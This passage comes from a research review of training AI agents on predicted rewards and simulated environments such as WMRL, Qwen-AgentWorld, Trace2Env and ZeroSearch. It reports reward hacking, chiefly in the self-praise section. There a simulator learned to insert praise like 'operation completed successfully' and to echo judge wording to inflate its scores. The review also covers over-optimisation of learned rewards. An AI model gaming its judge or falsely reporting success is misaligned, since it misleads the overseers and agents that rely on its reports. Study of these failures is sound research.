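| No training | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 883 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| Raw predictions only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 269 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Real and predicted, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| With extra weight on real runs | 14.9 | 26.2 | – | 18.0 | 31.2 | – |
| With isotonic regression | 15.7 | 28.1 | – | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
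| With both corrections | 16.4 | 28.8 | 286 | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Training on raw predictions alone gave both agents about 71% of the MLE-Dojo improvement that real runs gave, using less than a third of the GPU time. Mixing real results with uncorrected predictions added only 0.6 to 0.7 points on MLE-Dojo. Using the same real results to correct the predictions helped far more. Isotonic regression helped more than reweighting in all four comparisons, as the theory suggests, because the bound includes the full bias.

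The theory does not explain why the corrected method beat training on real runs alone. Under the paper's variance formula, eight real groups give a less noisy update than one real group and seven predicted ones. Some of the advantage may be luck, because Yang and colleagues average eight attempts per task but do not report repeated training runs. Another possible reason is that a single real run is a noisy measurement. *TasteVal* (2026) re-ran 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each with different random seeds and found variation that no predictor could remove. A predictor that does not reproduce this variation could sometimes give a steadier reward than the run itself.

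The predictor's accuracy is also unclear. Yang and colleagues do not report how often it ranked two attempts correctly. In one run, the warm-up error was about 1, meaning that the corrected predictions missed the real scores by about as much as the attempts in a group differed from one another. Part of that error was probably the same for every attempt in a group and so did no harm.

Other studies suggest that predicting experiment scores is hard even for much larger models. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 picked the better of two solutions 61.5% and 58.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models 269 proposed changes to Kaggle solutions. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change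 correctly for 82% of them, and its predictions and the real changes shared 49% of their variance (*R*² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. When the real improvement was 2 standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2. Rescaling the predictions with a rising curve can correct their size, but it can't recover the half of the variance that they miss.

Training the predictor may help more than using a larger one. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the same 4-billion-parameter model that WMRL uses and fine-tuned it on 497,056 logged runs. It predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of new programs, against 18.6% for the better of two larger models that were only prompted. Always predicting each contest's most common past result, without looking at the program, reached 55.2%, which beat both larger models. But the new programs came from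 the same 17 contests as the training data, so these figures don't show how well the predictor would do on an unfamiliar contest.

### When predictor and agent share a blind spot

Yang and colleagues used the same base model for both the agent and the predictor so that the scores could not pass knowledge from a stronger model to the agent. This makes the comparison with real training cleaner, but it also means the agent and the predictor can share the same mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly believes that a certain way of splitting the data is safe when it actually lets information from the test set into training, the agent will write programs that split the data this way and the predictor will rate them highly. Isotonic regression cannot undo this bias because it affects only one kind of solution.

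There is good evidence that related models make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. With other factors held equal, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested something closer to WMRL, six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors were overall.

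That adjustment matters because some errors are hard to spot, whichever model made them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. A model's prediction for its own idea was only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same idea (interval −0.06 to 0.08). But this comparison can only detect errors that the other models do not share, and leading models seem to share many. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly different models' mistakes correlate when they judge pairs of answers. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between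 leading models and small open ones.

Replacing WMRL's predictor with a similar model from another company might therefore change little, while a model of quite different ability might make more independent errors. Averaging several predictors also helps less than their number suggests. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation *ρ̄*, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ̄*)

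independent models. Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

Checking can still help when the same model does it. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can catch its own errors, including that a checker can concentrate on one claim at a time. WMRL's eight questions work this way. In one example, the agent's program used the literal text "DATA_DIR" as a folder name, and the predictor, asked only about files and columns, identified the line that would crash. Shared blind spots probably matter less for predicting crashes, whose causes are visible in the code, than for judging which of two working programs will score higher. Yang and colleagues did not test a predictor of equal size from a different family, so their results cannot show how much the shared origin hurt the predictions.

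The problem may grow during training, because the agent improves while the predictor stays frozen. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had one fixed model check mathematics answers from models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, presumably because stronger models make subtler errors. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds on corrections to the answers the checker rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These were single runs by a small company, but the gap is large.

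### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

Researchers knew this pattern long before anyone predicted Kaggle scores. In the best-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained language models against an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that as training moved the model away from its starting point, the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), then declined.

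The decomposition *r̂* = *r* + *b* + *ξ* shows why. Training favours attempts with a high *r̂*, which can be high because the attempt is good or because the predictor overrates it. Better attempts are easy to find early in training, but once they become scarce, the easiest way to raise the score is to increase *b*. The collapse of SWE-World's agent under a weak reward estimator was an extreme case of this.

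*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work in which the real reward could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that training favours. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, the real reward stayed near zero while the proxy climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers. The proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing.

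### Giving the real results to the predictor

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to propose changes to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different optimizer or learning-rate schedule. The agent's reward is the predicted improvement over a reference recipe, because measuring the real improvement would be too expensive. They estimate that testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run, at 45 GPU-hours each, would cost more than $16 million.

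The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, reads a set of real experimental records before it scores a proposal. The idea comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that such records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of the paper's test settings, the weakest of 13 models with records ranked proposals better than the strongest without them.

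Lin and colleagues started with 100 records. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, they actually ran about 30 of the agent's current proposals, chosen from those the predictor rated highest, and added the results to the predictor's prompt. Proposals that the predictor overestimates tend to be among its highest rated, which are also the ones that training is about to reinforce.

To measure the effect of these updates, Lin and colleagues also trained an agent against a predictor whose 100 records never changed, and extended both runs to 128 steps. They then tested how often each predictor correctly ranked two of its agent's proposals. The fixed predictor was right 72% of the time at step 16 and 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. The updated predictor was still right 61% of the time at step 128. Because the two agents were making different proposals by then, the researchers also scored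 identical proposals from step 96 with the old and the updated records. Accuracy was 46% with the old records and 61% with the updated ones.

For example, the fixed predictor gave a change in the number of tokens per optimizer update for a small model called NanoChat a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real reward was −1.46. The share of the agent's NanoChat training proposals that included this change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, five of the seven such proposals tested at the first update did worse than the reference recipe. The predictor's reward for the change then dropped to −1.66, and the share fell to 8%.

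WMRL could not have made this correction, because its curve adjusts the predicted score without regard to what the solution contains. It cannot lower the scores of one overrated type of proposal and leave others with the same predicted score alone. Adding a record to the prompt can lower the overrated type alone. However, a predictor that ranks proposals backwards does no lasting harm in WMRL if the fitted curve becomes flat. WMRL's anchor groups also train the agent directly on real scores, whereas Lin and colleagues use real results only to inform the predictor. A developer could combine the two methods.

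The agent in this study, Qwen3.8-27B, also comes from a different company from the predictor, which may reduce shared errors. But the fixed predictor still fell below chance, so this difference did not prevent over-optimisation. With an updated predictor, the agent's proposals for conventional language models reduced the validation loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, against 0.0065 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol itself. Generating the training data cost about $40,000. Real rewards were too expensive for a control run, so it is unknown how much better an agent trained on real results would have done.

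Real results can mislead a predictor too. When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals, the average improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. One of these tests replaced part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo model and happened to improve that model by 1.43%. The predictor then began to reward the change across the OLMo family. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals for OLMo models outside the training set, where it increased the loss by an average of 0.016 bits per byte.

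## One model that simulates seven kinds of environment

SWE-World's estimator and WMRL's predictor passed their errors to the agent through the agent's score. A judge model's errors can also reach an agent indirectly, when the judge scores a simulator during the simulator's training and the agent then practises on the simulator's replies. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a simulator this way and released it in June 2026. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a single model that imitates seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model works with text descriptions of the screen. It comes in two sizes, with 35 and 397 billion parameters.

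### Ten million trajectories, cleaned

The training data came from more than 10 million trajectories in real systems, and training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the text of trajectories, along with documents on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because imitating a hospital's records system, for example, takes some medical knowledge. Agent training normally masks the environment's replies, but this model had to learn to predict them. The team masked most of a reply's text only when the reply did little more than repeat the request.

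The second stage taught the simulator to reason before it replied. A general-purpose reasoning model wrote three candidate answers for each of 10,250 cases, a judge picked the best, and the team kept the 7,094 cases whose best answer scored high enough. The judge's preferences therefore influenced the simulator before reinforcement learning began.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on one step from each of 92,308 trajectories. Training collapsed when the team used several steps that shared the same opening text. Each step came with its true history, so the simulator never had to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when an agent practises in it.

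The team cleaned the training data by dropping phone, browser and desktop trajectories spoiled by HTTP errors or CAPTCHAs, along with steps that left the screen unchanged. An unchanged screen usually meant a slow system, and too many such examples would teach the simulator to copy the last screen whatever the agent did. The team also skipped the cycles of garbled output, error and retry that agents fall into. But this cleaning made failures rarer in the training data than in real environments, and one-sided training data can badly distort a simulator's replies, as it did in EnvSimBench.

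### Nine parts judge, one part program

In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model marks each simulated reply from 1 to 5 on five scales. Format covers layout, and factuality covers whether the stated facts are right. Consistency measures agreement with earlier replies, realism measures resemblance to the real system's behaviour, and quality measures whether the reply is complete without being wordy. Some examples also carry a small program that checks the reply and returns 1 or 0. If *m* is the average mark and *v* the program's verdict, the natural reading of the team's 9-to-1 mix is

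reward = 0.9 · 5*m* + 0.1 · 25*v*

An extra point on the average mark is then worth 4.5 and passing the check is worth 2.5, so a reply that fails the check still earns more than one that passes if the judge marks it 0.56 of a point higher. The mix could also mean that one example in ten uses a check and the other nine depend on the judge alone. The checks do not correct the other scores, whereas the real runs in WMRL do.

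The Qwen team also tried two simpler rewards. In one, the judge compared the simulator's reply and an earlier version's reply with the real output and chose the closer one. Training improved slowly because the judge's choice was unstable when both replies were plausible and differed only in wording.

For the other reward, the judge decided whether a reply looked as if it came from a real environment, and training produced almost no improvement. This is because a very good reply is almost identical to the real output, so the judge's verdict is close to random. Suppose a perfect reply passes for real 50% of the time and a slightly flawed one 40% of the time. The average rewards differ by 0.1, but each verdict is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it would take roughly 200 attempts of each kind to tell them apart reliably. The signal therefore gets weaker as the simulator gets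 better, whereas a judge that compares each reply with the real output can give a perfect reply full marks every time.

### Praise in the tool's reply

During reinforcement learning, the simulator began adding praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores.

An agent practising in such a simulator would read the praise as part of the tool's output. In the train example, the tool would report that the booking had succeeded and every field was correct, regardless of what had happened to the seat count. The judge's bias toward confident wording would thus give the agent false information about the environment. An agent that reads such reports after every call has little reason to check its work, and a verifier that reads the transcript could count them as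 evidence of success.

The Qwen team used three remedies for self-praise in the simulator's output. It kept the executable checks in the reward, since praise can't influence them. It had the judge sort the content of each reply by type and require an exact match wherever the right output is predictable, so praise there doesn't raise the reward. It also passed only the marked-off reply to the judge, which hid any self-praise in the simulator's reasoning. But praise can still appear in parts of the reply that the judge checks only for plausibility. The team doesn't report how many replies contained self-praise before and after the remedies, so their effect is hard to assess.

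Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much self-praise can hurt performance when nothing restrains it. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found self-praise in the answer. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. The artificial bonus is cruder than a real judge's preferences, so the size of the loss may not carry over to training with a real judge alone.

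Their results also suggest that self-praise can appear late. On some instruction-following tasks, a bonus for particular words took hold around step 116, while self-praise took hold around step 478. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so learning the task initially discouraged it. A flaw in a simulator could therefore go unnoticed for hundreds of steps.

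A second judge can catch the change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to score the same answers every 20 training steps. If one judge simply gives higher scores, the gap between the two stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular.

### Which of a judge's errors spread

Many of a judge's mistakes do little harm beyond the example where they occur. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used different judges over 814 runs to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it, but its answers to new questions barely changed.

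A judge's doubts did spread to the trained model when they covered a whole kind of question. One judge, at a strict setting, rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to answer 98% of the former-state questions it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader and set its verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The model refused 5% of questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not solve it either, because the judges doubted the same kind of answer.

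When a grader rewarded long answers, answers to new questions also grew longer in all eight runs. Self-praise is a matter of form too, so a simulator that learns it in one kind of environment would probably use it in the others. One misjudged file listing should do little harm, but a judge that consistently marks down terse error messages could teach the simulator to avoid them everywhere, and agents trained in its environments would not learn to handle them.

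The Qwen team's rubric offers some protection, because it compares each reply with the real output. In Yue and Vance's experiments, graders that had the answers made the models give up at most 2% of the former-state capitals. But the comparison can only check details the simulator could have known. When the agent opens a file for the first time, the rubric accepts any plausible contents, so the score still depends on what the judge considers plausible.

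This also makes one of the Qwen team's findings harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised a model's benchmark score by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software projects and 5.0 on MCP tools. The team concludes that the model learned how environments behave in general. But the gains in the other environments appeared within ten training steps, which could also mean the model learned what kind of reply the judge prefers. In the main training run, format and quality reached 90% of their total gains within 90 steps, while consistency and realism took about 250.

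### A benchmark with real outputs

The team's benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 steps from five strong agents' attempts at tasks in nine existing benchmarks. The simulator receives the true history and the next action, and GPT-5.2 compares the simulator's reply with the recorded real output on the same five scales. The scores run from 0 to 100.

The judge requires an exact match only for content the simulator could work out, such as the text of a file the agent wrote earlier. For facts about the system that the session has not revealed, such as the installed version of a compiler, it checks only that the answer is plausible. Process numbers and timestamps need only the right format and a sensible range. This avoids EnvSimBench's problem of marking unpredictable times as errors. A simulated train tool may therefore start with any believable number of seats, but must then stay consistent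 with it.

The Qwen team chose a judge with the same kind of test that had failed as a reward. Each candidate had to pick the real output from a pair, and GPT-5.2 did so most accurately. The test works better for choosing a judge because averaging the verdicts over many pairs reduces the noise. The team then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score every simulator. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but the three models' rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 means an identical order).

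Given that agreement, the ranking probably doesn't depend on how harshly one judge scores. All three judges could still share a preference, and their agreement doesn't establish which of two models with similar scores is better. With 16 models in the ranking, swapping the top two would lower a perfect correlation only to 0.997.

The top scores were close. The table gives the benchmark scores and the results of separate executable checks, which test whether a simulator follows instructions, reproduces errors and retains earlier changes.

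| Simulator | Judge's score | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.71 | 67.12 |
| Its base model, Qwen3.5 | 54.74 | 60.04 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 56.39 | 57.28 |
| Its base model, Qwen3.5 | 47.73 | 48.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 72.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 70.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 67.57 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.81 | 61.35 |

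Simulator training improved both model sizes on both measures, so the models learned more than how to score well with a judge. The larger model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.46 on the judge's score but trails it by 5.81 on the checks. A likely reason is that the simulator trained on the same five scales that the benchmark uses, while its rivals did not. The Qwen team describes its model as second on the checks, but by its own figures both Claude models are also ahead.

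Factuality was the weakest scale for all three judges. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's average mark for factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, while consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10.

*GlobeBench*, which the company Patronus AI released in October 2026, independently tested the smaller model. For each of its 1,632 items, a model predicts the result of one action, and the prediction is graded pass or fail against the result of executing that action. Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.46% and came 15th of 20 models, while GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%. Many of the other models were newer or larger, and the benchmark did not include the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld.

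Across all 20 models, the average pass rate was 43.5% when an action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed objects it did not name, as when deleting a customer also cancels that customer's bookings. Missing or extra fields were the only errors in 32% of the closed general-purpose models' failures, compared with 9% for the two specialised simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld and one of Patronus AI's own. Of the specialised simulators' failures, 60% contained a wrong value. Specialised training seems to have taught models which fields to include in a reply better than what values to put in them.

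### Whether fidelity pays

The Qwen team tested how useful its simulator was on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, scheduling, files and similar chores. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw. The team expanded a small pool of real trajectories into 4,000 simulated environments and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them for up to 50 turns per attempt. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two benchmarks of this kind of work.

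The same training with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator, a general model not trained for the role, gave 66.7 and 47.8, a gain of 1.3 and a loss of 0.1. Qwen3.6-Plus scores 7.9 points lower than the trained simulator on AgentWorldBench, so the better simulator produced the better agent. But two simulators are too few to show how much fidelity improves the agent, or which of the five scales matters. A run with GPT-5.4, which is about equal to the trained simulator on the judge's score and better on the checks, would have helped to separate the scales' effects. There was also no agent trained in the real software for comparison.

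Fidelity was not enough to produce large gains for agents that use MCP tools. Training in the plain simulation lowered the success rate on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark spanning 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. On MCPMark, which has 127 tasks, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6%, a gain of about four tasks.

The team then instructed the simulator to make tasks harder by returning occasional errors, splitting results over several pages, withholding intermediate results and letting some items in a batch fail. With these disturbances, the agent reached 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. Real services do all of these things too, but less often, so the disturbances change how frequently a situation occurs but not the right response to it. They also reintroduce some of the failures that the cleaning had removed from the simulator's training data. Too many disturbances could still mislead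 an agent. If every simulated error is temporary, for example, the agent may learn to resend a payment that the bank has refused for good reason.

The Qwen team also concludes from these results that a detailed initial state is the bottleneck. Without one, the simulator has to invent the contents of a database, and its answers become less reliable. The team says the plain simulation failed because the simulator had too little information. This is plausible, and the same thing happened in WebShop, where real search results brought the consistency ratio close to 1. But the instructions that added disturbances also told the simulator what final state the task required, so the published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the added information and how much from the added difficulty.

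The team also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict environment replies and then tested it as an agent, without further training. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The team did not compare this with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task, so part of the gain may not come from learning to predict environments. A judge's bias can also reach the agent more directly here, because the agent is the same model that was trained to score well with the judge.

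### An agent that plays the environment

Qwen-AgentWorld stores knowledge of environments in its weights and knowledge of the current session in the conversation. Long and colleagues moved both outside the model in Trace2Env, a system that needs no training. GPT-5.6 Sol first reads a few dozen recorded trajectories and writes a "worldbook" containing the possible actions, the variables that make up the state, the recorded steps, and the rules inferred from those steps, with links to the evidence.

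During a simulation, a model acts as the environment. For each action by the practising agent, it looks up relevant entries in the worldbook, the current state and the history. A program labels each entry from another session as reliable evidence, uncertain, or useful only for its format, so that one session's files don't turn up in another. The model then proposes a reply and a list of state changes. A check tries the changes on a copy of the state and saves them for later steps if they are valid.

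This design would keep the seat count in a real variable, but the count could still get stuck. The check can reject an invalid change, but it may not detect a missing one, and leaving changes out was the most common fault in EnvSimBench. Also, when the check rejects a proposal, the standard setting discards the state changes but still returns the reply, so the agent would read "booked" while the count stayed at 3.

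Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on single steps from part of AgentWorldBench and from three environments written as code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it averaged 75.94, against 69.51 for the same model with an ordinary prompt. On the benchmark's terminal steps, it scored 65.42, compared with 57.73 for the larger Qwen-AgentWorld. GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary prompt scored only 55.76 on those steps, so Trace2Env's lead does not come from a stronger underlying model. The worldbook helped most on tasks that appeared in the recorded trajectories. On terminal tasks absent from those trajectories, it added 3.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a gain within the margin of error.

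The larger differences appeared over whole episodes. As in the earlier study of text worlds, Long and colleagues replayed the agent's simulated actions in the real environment, using 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks.

| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
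| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

In ALFWorld, at least 94% of attempts in the prompted simulator were false successes. In one example that suggests why, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box on a coffee table, but this version of ALFWorld accepts only "move". The real environment replies that nothing happens, while the prompted simulator reported that the box was on the table and kept its later responses consistent with that. A simulator that always made this mistake would invalidate almost every task that ends with placing an object. Trace2Env replied that nothing had happened, and the agent checked its inventory, asked for help, found the right command and finished the task.

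The fine-tuned simulators in the earlier study had a consistency ratio of at least 0.96 on ALFWorld but needed 40,000 recorded attempts, whereas Trace2Env used 40. Its results in SciWorld were weaker. At least 27.5% of attempts there were false successes, which is enough to distort training.

Long and colleagues did not train an agent in Trace2Env, and doing so would be expensive. Each simulated terminal step took about five model calls and cost $0.19, compared with about $0.04 for a single prompt. Terminal trajectories in the Qwen team's data average 12 steps, so one attempt would cost about $2.20. A single pass over a terminal training set, with 38,000 attempts, would cost about $85,000. A simpler version that looks up a fixed set of entries and makes one prediction kept about 80% of the improvement for 29% of the cost.

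## Simulated search engines

A language model that simulates a search engine typically errs by stating false facts. For example, a simulated results page about the 2018 Tour de France can have the right layout and tone but put the wrong rider in third place. The model doesn't have to track changing records, such as seat counts, because a search engine keeps no records that an agent can change.

Developers accept that risk because live search is expensive and its quality varies from query to query. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching, with a language model in place of Google. They estimated that the roughly 64,000 searches in one training run would cost $587 through a commercial service that supplies Google's results, and $71 with a 14-billion-parameter simulator running on rented processors.

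### How ZeroSearch writes its documents

To build the simulator, the team had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and saved each query with the documents the engine returned. A judge model labelled a document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy otherwise. The team then fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write both kinds of document. The prompt asks for five documents of about 30 words each, and includes the agent's question and the correct answer to make up for what a small model doesn't know. Swapping the word "useful" for "noisy" in the prompt changes the quality of the documents.

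While the agent trains, the simulator returns noisy documents more and more often. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noise is

*p_i* = *p_s* + (*p_e* − *p_s*) · (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / 3

where *p_s* and *p_e* are the starting and final probabilities. For the 7-billion-parameter agents it rose from 0 to 0.75 and was still only 0.25 at the halfway point, so an agent could learn to use the tool before it had to cope with poor results. This schedule gave better agents than a constant 50% of noise, by 1.9 points for one small model and 1.2 for another. But the schedules for those two models ended at 25% and 50%, so they also contained less noise overall, and the comparison cannot separate the amount of noise from its timing.

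The reward measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, and it penalises extra words. The team chose it after agents trained with an earlier reward learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one.

### Against agents trained on Google

Every trained agent then answered questions from seven public collections using the real Google. The team trained the comparison agents on live Google results with Search-R1, an established recipe for reinforcement learning with search. Agents trained on simulated results had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Most of these gaps could be chance, because the published percentages imply only about 3,000 test questions. Three quarters of the largest gap came from one collection, PopQA, where the agent trained on simulated results scored 44.8% and the comparison agent scored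 26.0%. Still, six results in the same direction make it unlikely that the simulator was a much worse training environment than Google.

The table shows how the quality of the simulator affected one agent, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Source of search results in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8% |
| No search, answers from memory | 18.5% |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, prompted | 29.4% |
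| 14-billion-parameter simulator, prompted | 31.5% |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, fine-tuned | 30.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter simulator, fine-tuned | 33.5% |
| 14-billion-parameter simulator, fine-tuned | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Even the smallest simulator, without fine-tuning, produced 86% as much improvement as Google did. This fits Tang and colleagues' argument that an agent can learn to use a tool from false replies.

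### Two ways for facts to go wrong

The paper's sample documents contain many invented details. When asked for useful documents about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the simulator wrote one that correctly named Tom Dumoulin, whose name was in its prompt, but placed Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. Two other "useful" documents give the years 1994 and 2018 for Caleb Carr's novel *The Angel of Darkness*, which came out in 1997. The agent's reward depends only on its final answer, so mistakes like these do not lower it.

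Masking stops the agent from learning to write such documents itself, and it raised the average score of one ZeroSearch agent from 34.5% to 36.1%. But agents also restate what they have read. In the paper's examples, their reasoning often begins "Based on the search results", and the update covers that text. If the final answer is right, the update reinforces any false detail the agent repeated before giving it. The lasting damage is probably small, because the reward never favours a false detail over a true one. Yue and Vance's experiments also suggest that a memorised error rarely spreads to other questions.

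A more serious worry is that the agent may learn to trust search results too readily. In the paper's examples, noisy documents leave the answer out, whereas bad pages on the real web may give a wrong one. The agent therefore practises searching again when the results lack an answer, but gets little practice in choosing between conflicting claims. The prompt for useful documents contains the correct answer, so an agent that believes the first answer it reads will usually be rewarded.

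The agent can also skip the search, because ZeroSearch's training questions are about the real world and an answer the model remembers from its original training earns the same reward as one it looked up. *MemGym* (2026), an environment for testing whether agents retain information over long tasks, had the same problem. In a pilot, models that had kept nothing from earlier steps still scored 0.70 to 0.85. The score fell to 0.11 after the developers replaced real names and numbers with invented ones, though they repaired the verifier and the retry procedure at the same time.

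*SSRL* (2025) trains agents on search results they write themselves from memory, and reports that they can then use real results if the format stays the same. This is further evidence that a search routine learned without true documents can transfer to real search, but the training does not correct the agent's existing false beliefs.

### Worlds in which every fact is invented

Of the seven environments in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, search was the hardest to simulate. The best score was 37.82 out of 100, from the paper's own larger model, compared with 54.66 in the next-hardest environment, web browsing. Part of the difficulty comes from the test, because the judge checks simulated results for the facts and sources in the real ones, and no model can work out which pages a live engine returned on a particular day.

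The executable checks are fairer in this respect, but their results were not encouraging either. The larger simulator passed 59.0% of the search checks, fewer than its base model (63.5%) or Claude Opus 4.6 (77.6%), and 56.1% of the search checks that test whether a simulator follows explicit instructions.

The Qwen team built 1,000 fictional worlds for agent training instead of imitating a real search engine, because it worried that agents trained on an imitation might later treat fabricated facts as true. For each world, language models collected real documents on a subject, designed a database in the same style and filled it with 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts. One world, for example, contains a smartphone market ranking for 2029. A database query then produced the correct answer, and a model wrote a question to fit it. Automatic checks confirmed that the invented facts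 could not be found online.

The agent therefore cannot answer from memory, and the correct answer does not depend on the simulator. But if a simulated page contradicts the database, an agent that reports the page accurately is still marked wrong.

The simulator's instructions also made searching harder. Result snippets had to "tease information without fully answering", and each results page mixed relevant entries with background material. The agent had to open pages with a second tool to get the full facts.

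The team tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require filling in a table from many web pages, and reported F1 scores for single items and for whole rows. F1 combines the share of the agent's table that is correct with the share of the required table that the agent found.

| Training of a 35-billion-parameter agent | F1 by item | F1 by row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 13.7% |
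| Live search engine | 45.6% | – |
| Simulated search in fictional worlds | 50.3% | 24.2% |
| Predicting environments' replies, no practice as an agent | 46.2% | 20.1% |

Training in the fictional worlds also raised the scores of an agent with 397 billion parameters on real search tasks, from 70.1% to 74.0% by item and from 45.7% to 51.7% by row.

### Transferable skill or a weak baseline

The comparison with live search is less convincing than the gains themselves. It covers only the first 60 training steps. The two agents also cannot have trained on the same questions, because a live engine has no pages about the fictional worlds, and the team does not describe the live agent's questions. In the last row of the table, an agent trained only to predict environments' replies, without calling a search tool during that training, did as well as the one trained on the live engine, so the live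 run was a modest standard to beat.

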